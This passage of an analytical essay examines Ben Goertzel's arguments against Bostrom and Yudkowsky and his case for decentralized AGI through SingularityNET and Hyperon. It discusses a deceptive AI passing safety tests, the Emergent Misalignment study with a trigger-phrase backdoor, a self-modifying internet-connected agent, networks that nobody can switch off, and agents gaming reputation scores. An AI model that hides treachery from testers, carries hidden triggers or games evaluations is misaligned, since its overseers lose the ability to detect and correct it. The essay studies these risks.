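Goertzel accepted that nobody can rule out an AI turning on its makers, but saw no reason to think it especially likely. He proposed studying it in simulations and in AIs below the human level, to find out when it happens and whether a closer relationship between an AI and its makers makes it rarer. Good results would be hard to interpret. Suppose a trustworthy AI passes a safety test 99% of the time. If an untrustworthy AI is clever enough to pass just as often, passing is no evidence of trustworthiness. The test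 works better on an AI too weak to fool anyone, but its successor could still become dangerous by thinking of something the weaker AI had not.

Still, Goertzel's proposal is better than this makes it sound. If good behavior could never count in an AI's favor, people would have to suspect every AI forever, including the ones they already use. Besides counting how often a system passes a test, researchers can train a weak system to behave badly under certain conditions, then learn which methods detect it. Such experiments can't prove that a superintelligence is safe, but they can show how treachery arises and what it looks like inside the system.

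### Open-ended intelligence

Most of Goertzel's objections come from a different view of the mind. Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat an intelligent system as something that maximizes a goal or a reward. Goertzel preferred the theory of open-ended intelligence, by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. They describe intelligence as a process in which many interacting parts become better coordinated over time without a preset goal. Their examples include evolution, the growth of a brain, beehives and slime molds.

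Human goals fit this picture fairly well, since they change over time and explain only part of what people do. As a child grows up, she becomes interested in different things, as well as getting better at achieving what she wanted at five. Goertzel thought Yudkowsky's ideal AGI could never develop in this sense, because it would keep maximizing its original goal whatever it learned. OpenCog is an awkward example for him, since he describes it as far more goal-driven than any human. He expected its goals to guide it without fully controlling it, and perhaps to serve only as scaffolding while its own intelligence began to develop.

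If he is right, some of Bostrom's disasters become less likely. A mind that reconsiders its goals might stop after making a few million paperclips. Goertzel also thought that a cooperative system open to feedback would be less likely to interpret people's requests absurdly. But the objection to his Mickey Mouse argument applies here as well, since a mind that can abandon the goal of making paperclips can also abandon kindness. He had already accepted that a freely self-modifying AGI will probably lose the human-friendly goals it starts with. The idea of open-ended intelligence explains why this would happen, but doesn't show that the new goals would be better.

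He addressed this in the IEET article with a second claim, the Value Evolution Thesis, which he also published in the journal paper *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*. He described people who upgrade their own brains carefully, one step at a time, and let friends undo any change that seems to go badly wrong. After enough steps, their values would probably be radically different from ours. Goertzel argued that an AGI with human values, improving itself with the same care, would end up with roughly the same range of values as theirs, provided it believed that a mind can move from a brain to a computer and remain the same mind. He called this an unusual kind of human-friendliness, but the only kind anyone could sensibly ask for.

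Many people would want more than the thesis that two possible futures would be similar, since both could be terrible for anyone who declined the upgrade. Goertzel suspected that nearly all superintelligences will converge on "Joy, Growth and Choice", but he added that these universal values probably include many specific value systems that people today would find abhorrent. His own theory also has some of what he rejected in Bostrom's. In 2015 he suggested that self-preservation might be an idea borrowed from humans and other animals, but in 2026 he told Shapira that all complex self-organizing systems have a drive to maintain their boundaries and a drive to grow beyond what they were.

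### Who should be allowed to build it?

Goertzel also disliked the politics he found in the book, which he called "vanguardism", the view that only a small, select group can be trusted to build superintelligence. His main evidence was a passage in which Bostrom considers an international project run as "an extremely tightly controlled joint enterprise". Its scientists might have to work in isolation, communicating with the outside only through one vetted channel. Bostrom adds that such a project could in principle represent all of humanity and employ a single scientist. Goertzel wondered whether that scientist would be Yudkowsky. He also quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called the plan "the highway to tyranny" and asked who would control the few.

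Tsegaye's question is good, but Goertzel treats a tentative passage as a proposal. Bostrom wrote that the scientists would "perhaps" need isolation and that the required security might be nearly impossible to achieve. The example of a single scientist illustrates that many people can have a say in a project's aims without working on it. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of this part of the book, Bostrom wanted collaboration partly because rival projects might neglect safety to win, and partly so that more people would share the benefits. He also proposed that superintelligence should serve all of humanity and widely shared ethical ideals. In the same summary, Miles Brundage objects that a highly secretive project makes less sense if building AI turns out to be long, incremental work.

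In a passage about enhancing human brains, Bostrom wrote that progress on controlling a superintelligence may depend on extreme intellectual ability, and that trial and error seems to have only a limited role. Goertzel read this as a sign that Bostrom trusted a small, select team more than ordinary science and engineering. Goertzel put more trust in experiment and wanted the insight of many people, which open-source projects like OpenCog can draw on. He also doubted that governments could enforce restrictions on AI. They struggle to control nuclear weapons, even though these need rare materials and expensive machinery. AI needs less of both and is useful for almost everything.

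Goertzel gave another reason not to slow down. Biotechnology and nanotechnology are making it possible for fewer people with less training to do more damage, and an AGI might be able to stop them. He put the odds of AGI killing everyone at "not that high" and the odds of it saving people from terrorists with advanced technology at "pretty high". He said these were guesses, but the danger from other technologies is a real reason against delay. Suppose those technologies carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which AGI would remove. A ten-year delay would then add about one percentage point of risk, and would still be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AGI by more than that.

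Goertzel returned to his idea of an "AGI Nanny" to handle the transition. It would hold power only temporarily, while more advanced AGI developed at a measured pace. He admitted that this would be a police state of a sort, though he hoped for one with compassionate ethics and no material scarcity. The idea fits badly with the rest of his article, because a nanny has to keep its goals while it holds power and then give that power up, and Goertzel had just argued that advanced minds do not keep their goals. Someone would also have to decide what the nanny forbids, which raises Tsegaye's question again.

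Goertzel took his general rule from the transhumanist philosopher Max More, whose proactionary principle calls for protecting people's freedom to innovate and for regulators to weigh lost opportunities along with risks. Goertzel likes to imagine a caveman warning his friends that farming could kill everybody. The caveman might have been right that this was possible, but humanity would still be living in caves if it had listened. However, a crop failure in one village did not destroy all the others. More's principle also calls for restrictions proportional to the possible harm, and Goertzel conceded that Bostrom could use this to justify extreme measures even if the harm is unlikely.

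### What have language models shown?

In 2015, Goertzel and Bostrom were arguing about machines that did not yet exist. By the time of his 2025 essay, Goertzel thought that large language models had shown Bostrom and Yudkowsky to be wrong, because intelligence and values "aren't orthogonal". Developers can influence a model's behavior through training, which he took as a hint that machines can learn values. He also noted that mammals are smarter than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate. Octopuses, however, are also intelligent, and they sometimes eat each other. The point about training is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a kind machine, but it does not count against the orthogonality thesis, because developers should be able to change a machine's values if values can vary independently of intelligence.

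Goertzel told Shapira in 2026 that the thesis was "very dishonest and misleading", because he held that a mind's goals are interwoven with the rest of it. He also said that its basic claim was probably true, but that he was less sure whether a large share of possible superintelligences would have distasteful values. He thought only the ones people build matter. He had tried and failed to convince himself that a superintelligence would become compassionate even if it started out nasty. He did have a mathematical argument that an already compassionate superintelligence with the right design will probably stay compassionate as it modifies itself. He could not extend this argument to systems that are barely at the human level, because they lack the resources to predict what a change to their own code will do.

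This is a large concession, because if a nasty superintelligence may stay nasty and a kind one will probably stay kind, then intelligence does not determine values, and the outcome depends on how the machine starts out. It also differs greatly from his 2015 view that an AGI would probably abandon its original goals.

Recent experiments suggest that the starting point is easy to get wrong. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The effect almost disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer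 security class.

Goertzel can fairly cite this as evidence that values are interwoven with the rest of a mind, because one bad habit changed the model's whole character. It also shows that a small amount of training can make a helpful model malicious while leaving it able to write fluent answers and working code. The team trained another version to write insecure code only when a request contained a certain phrase, and that version mostly showed no malice unless someone used the phrase. This supports Goertzel's view that researchers can study something like a treacherous turn in weak systems, but it also supports Bostrom's warning, since a tester who did not know the phrase would have seen little wrong.

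Goertzel's own experiments have run into smaller failures. He told Shapira about OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a language model with a symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code while it talks to a user. It sometimes edits itself until it stops working, or misunderstands what the user wants and does something else. His team now has it try each change on a copy of itself first. Goertzel has recommended learning from weak systems like this since 2010, and the agent did not yet have the compassionate goal system he plans to give it. But a trial on a copy mainly shows whether the agent still works. Detecting a change in its goals would take a different test. The researchers in Bostrom's story kept their AI in a sealed environment until it had passed its tests, whereas OmegaClaw is connected to the internet because Goertzel finds a sealed-off version much less interesting.

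## How do these arguments support SingularityNET's case for decentralized AGI?

OmegaClaw comes from SingularityNET, which Goertzel has led since 2017. SingularityNET is an online market where AI programs, called agents, sell services to people and to one another. For example, an agent that translates documents might pay another agent to read the scanned pages first. Agents pay in the network's own cryptocurrency, and the network records the payments on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single owner controls it.

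At the launch, Bitcoin Magazine quoted the 2017 white paper, which lists the freedom of agents to "exchange work and subcontract" among the design's advantages. The second white paper, *A Decentralized, Open Market and Network for AIs* (SingularityNET, 2019), added that the benefits of AI should not go only to a few powerful institutions, and that the network should "incentivize and reward beneficial players".

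According to Built on Cardano's summary of the white paper, the network sets aside a share of its tokens as "benefit tokens". Users receive votes each month to choose tasks that would help part of society, such as research to cure a disease. The tokens presumably pay the agents that do the work. Only users with a good enough reputation can vote, and the SingularityNET Foundation must approve any change to the network that users vote for, so this version of the design still had a central authority.

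Paying agents in tokens is a sensible way to fund useful work such as disease research, but it is a weak safety measure, because an agent seeking tokens will do the research whatever it plans to use them for.

### Where the idea came from

In 2025 Goertzel explicitly tied SingularityNET to his dispute with Yudkowsky. The claim that the dispute led him to found it is only an inference, and he traces the idea to much earlier. He told Shapira that around 1973 he bought a used copy of *The Prometheus Project* by the physicist Gerald Feinberg. Feinberg expected machines smarter than people within a few decades, and wanted the United Nations to place computers all over the world so that everyone could vote on what the new technology should be for. When the web arrived, Goertzel decided that AI should be decentralized like the internet. He called himself "sort of an anarcho-socialist" at the time,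 and the libertarians on the Extropy list annoyed him.

Goertzel also had a technical reason to favor decentralized AGI. *A Reputation System for Artificial Societies* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2018) describes a route to AGI in which general intelligence emerges from a network of many interacting agents. Someone who believes this has a reason to build such a network even if AGI poses no danger. In the 2015 article on Bostrom, Goertzel described OpenCog as an attempt to move the center of AGI development away from the largest corporations.

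### The case for open development

Goertzel first defended open development at length in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), written with Joel Pitt, his colleague on OpenCog. Goertzel and Pitt accepted that nobody could guarantee a Friendly AI and looked for ways to improve the odds. They called their preference for openness an intuition and said that neither open nor closed development was a panacea.

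They distrusted self-appointed elites, even saintly ones. Somebody can corrupt a secret project's leader, a government can seize the project, or a member can defect with the code. They argued that an open project gets more criticism, citing the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". They also thought a ban on AGI would fail. Once some achievement made AGI look close, countries would gain too much from ignoring the ban, and the work would move to places that cared less about ethics.

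Goertzel and Pitt's nine methods include teaching an AGI ethics in stages, giving it a stable hierarchy of goals, keeping its early self-improvement slow with many people involved, building a community of AGIs that support one another, and developing AGI "sooner not later". A closed laboratory could use most of these methods. Openness makes slow self-improvement harder to ensure, because anyone with a copy can skip it. The reason for hurrying is also weaker now. Goertzel and Pitt wanted AGI to arrive before there was enough computing infrastructure for careless developers to rush ahead by brute force, and Goertzel now says that trillion-dollar companies are doing roughly that.

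The obvious danger of open code is that someone will copy it and use it for harm. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged this, and in 2015 Goertzel gave the example of ISIS or a dictator. Both times, his answer was about the abilities of the people likely to misuse it. Textbooks and the internet already contain much dangerous knowledge, but terrorists make little use of it, apparently because people who join terrorist groups can rarely turn cutting-edge science into working machines. He expected such groups to progress much more slowly than the world's open developers.

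This observation applies well to most technologies but poorly to AGI, because a finished AGI supplies the skill that these groups lack. A group too incompetent to build one may still be able to download one and ask it for help.

### From "not proven" to "safer"

In the 2025 essay, Goertzel repeats his argument that the Institute went from "AGI might kill everyone" to "AGI will almost certainly kill everyone" without good reason. He then gives his reasons for SingularityNET and for the ASI Alliance, which SingularityNET formed with other blockchain projects. He writes that doom scenarios usually involve a single builder, while an AGI that thousands or millions of people help to develop and govern is less likely to end up with a narrow and destructive goal. He calls decentralized development "technically safer", for reasons similar to those that often make open-source software safer.

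Goertzel's rebuttal of the Scary Idea does not show that AGI should be decentralized. If it is fairly easy to raise a kind AGI, OpenAI can raise one too. Goertzel replies that a company will raise its AGI to make money and an army will raise one to win wars. That is a reasonable worry, but it concerns who controls AGI and does not depend on his rebuttal. The rebuttal does remove an objection to decentralization, because letting thousands of groups build AGIs would be reckless if nearly every AGI without a proof of safety were deadly. The case for decentralization therefore requires Goertzel to be right about the Scary Idea, but it also requires other arguments.

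The comparison with open-source software only partly supports SingularityNET's case. Users of an open program install fixes for security holes because they don't want the holes, but someone who has copied an AGI to misuse it will not install a fix that stops the misuse.

A reader of the essay also pointed out that it misstates the book. Yudkowsky and Soares warn about superintelligence built with anything like current methods, but they do not say that beneficial AGI is impossible. Goertzel agrees that larger language models alone won't lead to AGI, and he is designing Hyperon, OpenCog's successor, to work quite differently. So the disagreement may be somewhat narrower than he makes it sound, though Hyperon also uses neural networks, and Yudkowsky would hardly trust it without a good theory of why it is safe.

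### The seven hinges

Goertzel made his fullest case in June 2026 in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, a reply to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic wanted the world to be able to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, with a way for rival laboratories to check that the others had stopped. OpenAI wanted the United States to stay ahead and defensive uses of AI to grow faster than offensive ones.

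He began by choosing the less demanding of two goals that people call "alignment". One is an AI that shares human values. The other, which he named "acatastrophe", is an AI that never does anything horrible to humans. Such an AI could have very strange tastes, but it would not kill, enslave or torment humanity. Acatastrophe still permits people to turn themselves into something else by choice over generations.

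The distinction is useful, but the easier goal is still hard to achieve, because an AGI's refusal to harm people also has to persist through every rewrite of its code.

Goertzel wrote that he was "certainly not" claiming that decentralization is automatically safe. It rules out some problems but makes others more likely. He thinks whether it is safer than a closed approach depends on seven conditions, which he calls hinges. In assessing them, he assumes that Hyperon will run on ASI:Chain, a blockchain that SingularityNET and its partners plan to launch around the end of 2026.

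| Hinge | The question | Goertzel's answer for Hyperon |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does the first AGI need giant computers that governments can find and limit? | No, it can run on ordinary machines around the world. |
| Observability | Can people see what a near-AGI is doing, including changes to its own code? | Yes, because it does much of its thinking in logic and programs that people can read. |
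| Takeoff | Will self-improvement be gradual or sudden? | Nobody knows, but small, readable changes are easier to follow. |
| Forkability | Can someone split off a copy and use it alone? | They can copy the code, but not the network that makes it powerful. |
| Lead-scaling | Will the network stay ahead of a breakaway copy? | Yes, because it improves faster as more people join. |
| Offense–defense | Does an early advantage help attackers or defenders more? | Many watchers help defenders, though engineered diseases may be an exception. |
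| Stewardship | Are the people in charge well-meaning and competent? | A collective with good rules is closer to the public interest than a company or a state. |

### Could anyone pause it?

Goertzel takes it as given that governments have no chokepoint through which to stop AGI. A pause depends on their being able to find large training runs, and they would have nothing to find if AGI can run anywhere. So he says the useful question is which decentralized design will survive. But a pause remains possible if AGI turns out to need big data centers, and if it doesn't, that may well be because Goertzel's own work removed the need. Since removing the chokepoint is one of his aims, he cannot treat its absence as a neutral condition that his design copes with. His best reply is that someone else would remove it anyway, and he does argue that AI capabilities spread to everyone within months.

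If nobody can switch off a decentralized network, nobody can withdraw an unsafe system that runs on it. Suppose a million machines run Hyperon and a researcher discovers that a certain kind of request makes it dangerous. A company could take its own model offline that afternoon. With Hyperon, someone would have to persuade the network's members to update, and the members who most need persuading are the least likely to agree.

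The speed of self-improvement makes this worse. Goertzel told Shapira that a human-level AGI could become ten to a hundred times as efficient by rewriting its own software, even before it designs better chips. He expects the takeoff to last months instead of a week only because the AGI may be "a little tentative" about operating on itself. He also said that rival AGIs in an arms race could not risk being tentative. A decentralized world may contain many rivals, and a copy of an AGI without this caution would improve faster than the cautious original.

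Goertzel does not favor a voluntary slowdown either. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which asked the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly signed on, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. Goertzel responded two days later with *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). He granted that much of what the slowdown's supporters said was reasonable, but thought their sincere worry was "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest" and with elitism.

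Goertzel's explanation is that evolution gave people both selfish and cooperative motives, civilization put the two out of balance, and people deceive themselves about how well they manage the conflict. On this view, Amodei probably describes his own motives in a way that protects his self-image. This may be true, but a person with mixed motives can still be right about what to do. Goertzel admitted that the same explanation applies to him, and he also leads a project that has a token to sell.

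One idea in the essay also supports slowing down. Goertzel thinks of evil as something that happens to people, companies and nations when they lose their balance, and he says the usual cause is a struggle over limited resources. A race between AI laboratories is such a struggle. If he is right, an agreement to race less should make everyone involved behave somewhat better, whatever their reasons for signing it.

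### Would copies be weak enough?

Goertzel calls forkability the crux. When a company releases an ordinary model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can download them and remove the model's safeguards through further training. He thinks Hyperon would be different because most of its power would lie in a shared, constantly updated model of the world and in thousands of agents that know and trust one another. Someone who stole a copy would get a snapshot without access to the shared model or the other agents, while the network kept improving.

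This replaces Goertzel's answer from 2012 and 2015, which relied on bad actors being slow. His 2026 answer relies on their copies being weak, which is a better argument because it doesn't assume that terrorists will always be poor engineers. But it is in tension with the chokepoint argument, because the more a small group can do with ordinary hardware, the less it needs the network. Goertzel concedes that a determined state could rebuild much of the network's advantage elsewhere, and he has proposed a cryptographic technique to make copying harder.

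Even a weak copy of the network could do catastrophic harm. Goertzel himself gives the example of an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the network, which might help a small group make a disease that kills most of humanity while the group waits in a bunker. The network's greater intelligence would then be of little use, since nobody can take back a virus once it is released. He answers that secrecy doesn't offer reliable protection either, because spies steal secrets.

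Whether decentralized AGI is safer depends heavily on defense, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a single closed laboratory has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, while 1,000 groups with their own AGIs each have a 0.01% chance of attempting one. If nobody can stop an attempt, the total risk from the groups is about 10%, even though each group is 200 times safer than the laboratory. If the other groups stop 99% of attempts, the risk falls to 0.1%. Decentralization is safer in this example once defenders can stop about four attempts in five. They might well manage that with computer viruses, but Goertzel himself doubts that any design makes it easy with engineered diseases.

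### Would many AGIs keep one another in check?

In their 2026 debate, Shapira told Goertzel that he would love a future of decentralized AI but could not see how a balance would work if everyone had access to something superhuman. Goertzel answered by dividing the future into stages.

After superintelligence, Goertzel expects the AIs to merge into a "mindplex", something between a society and a single mind. AIs can exchange parts of their minds directly, and he thinks cooperating agents can solve more problems than agents that hide things from each other. Shapira asked whether a mindplex would help if each AI in it were selfish. Goertzel agreed that it might not, and later added that a mindplex could be malevolent. Cooperation makes a group more effective at whatever it wants, so the mindplex's safety would come from its members' kindness, and a single AGI that was just as kind would be safe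 too.

Goertzel worries most about the earlier stage, when AGI is at or slightly above the human level and people are trying to use it for their own ends. Of two bad options, he would rather have groups in every country pursuing their own aims with AGI than have Trump, Xi and Putin each controlling a big one. He dismisses a third option, a wise world government, as science fiction. Many people would share his preference, but three rivals can at least talk to each other, and each knows whom to blame after an attack. Deterrence and negotiation become much harder with thousands of groups.

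Goertzel expects an AGI's kindness to come from its upbringing. He told Shapira that alignment is like raising children, and that he did not find it hard to raise three kind adults. Shapira objected that human children are born with a capacity for compassion. Goertzel agreed, and said that developers would have to build the equivalent into an AGI, make compassion one of its top goals, and then raise it by working with it on useful things like education and medicine. He thinks this is no harder than other major engineering projects.

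Good parenting is an odd argument for decentralization, though, since parents can raise a child well partly because strangers cannot copy the child and raise the copy as they please. Goertzel says a person could also raise a child "like an attack dog", and open code would let anyone try this with an AGI.

When Shapira asked for the probability of doom, Goertzel said nobody has a rational way to estimate it and, pressed for a number, chose "π percent" because pi is a nice number. But he said he would turn up a dial that made every AI project go twice as fast, because he thinks his own group will get there first anyway. This is a surprising reason from a critic of vanguardism, because if the outcome depends on the right people winning, he and Bostrom disagree mainly about who those people are.

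### Who would govern the network?

Goertzel argues that a company ultimately serves its shareholders and a state serves its own power, while a decentralized network serves some blend of its participants' interests. But those participants are only part of humanity. In the same June 2026 post, he worries about people in the Central African Republic who may be unable to pay their phone bills while richer countries adjust to AGI. Those people would have little voice in a network whose members contribute computers, code or tokens.

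Goertzel admits that wealthy token holders could capture the voting, which he calls an unsolved engineering problem. ASI:Chain is supposed to limit this risk by giving weight to reputation and by placing some decisions outside collective control. A DL News interview also mentions time locks, which delay a change so that people can object.

Reputation is an unreliable basis for decentralized AGI. Kolonin and colleagues designed their reputation system to resist manipulation, and *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how SingularityNET wanted agents to rank one another, with the rankings affecting both their rewards and their influence over the network. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *AgentReputation*, point out that agents in similar markets can learn to satisfy the evaluation instead of doing good work, and that being good at one task is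 little evidence of being good at another. On x402, the largest market for AI agents, *Anduin* (2026) puts the cost of manipulating a typical provider's reputation at $0.0027. SingularityNET may do much better than x402, but its members would have far more to gain from cheating if reputation helped decide how a superintelligence behaves.

### Is Hyperon close enough to matter?

All of this assumes that Hyperon, or something like it, becomes one of the first AGIs. If a company gets there first with a closed model, Hyperon's readable reasoning won't protect anyone from it. Goertzel writes that his team may not be far from outperforming the big companies' language models "in key practical ways", but he offers little evidence. He told Shapira that Hyperon's basic infrastructure took three years to build and now works, and that his team is still moving two decades of prototypes onto it. OmegaClaw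 impressed him more than anything he had built before, though he said its advantages do not necessarily show up on benchmarks.

OmegaClaw's memory and logic may be easy to inspect, but many of its abilities come from its language model, the kind of black box that Goertzel criticizes. He hopes to fix this with predictive coding, a way of training neural networks that needs less central coordination and lets them keep learning while they work. He says nobody has scaled it up yet, and he thinks reaching human-level AGI will probably require it.

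Money is another obstacle, because Goertzel does not expect to raise as much as OpenAI or Anthropic. He is counting on volunteers, as the Linux project did, and on the spare computing power of everyone's phones and laptops. SingularityNET pays developers from tokens it kept back at the start. Its token merged with two others in 2024 to form ASI, which had a market value of $541 million when Goertzel spoke to Shapira. He hopes customers will eventually pay perhaps $500 a month for an AI assistant whose agents use ASI tokens to hire other agents behind the scenes.

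Even so, Goertzel said the work was outgrowing SingularityNET and needed far more computing power. He is therefore starting OpenBGI, a company paired with a nonprofit, which will use its own server farms as well as the decentralized network. He said it was set up the way OpenAI should have been, with agreements to stop the company from crushing the nonprofit once AGI arrives.
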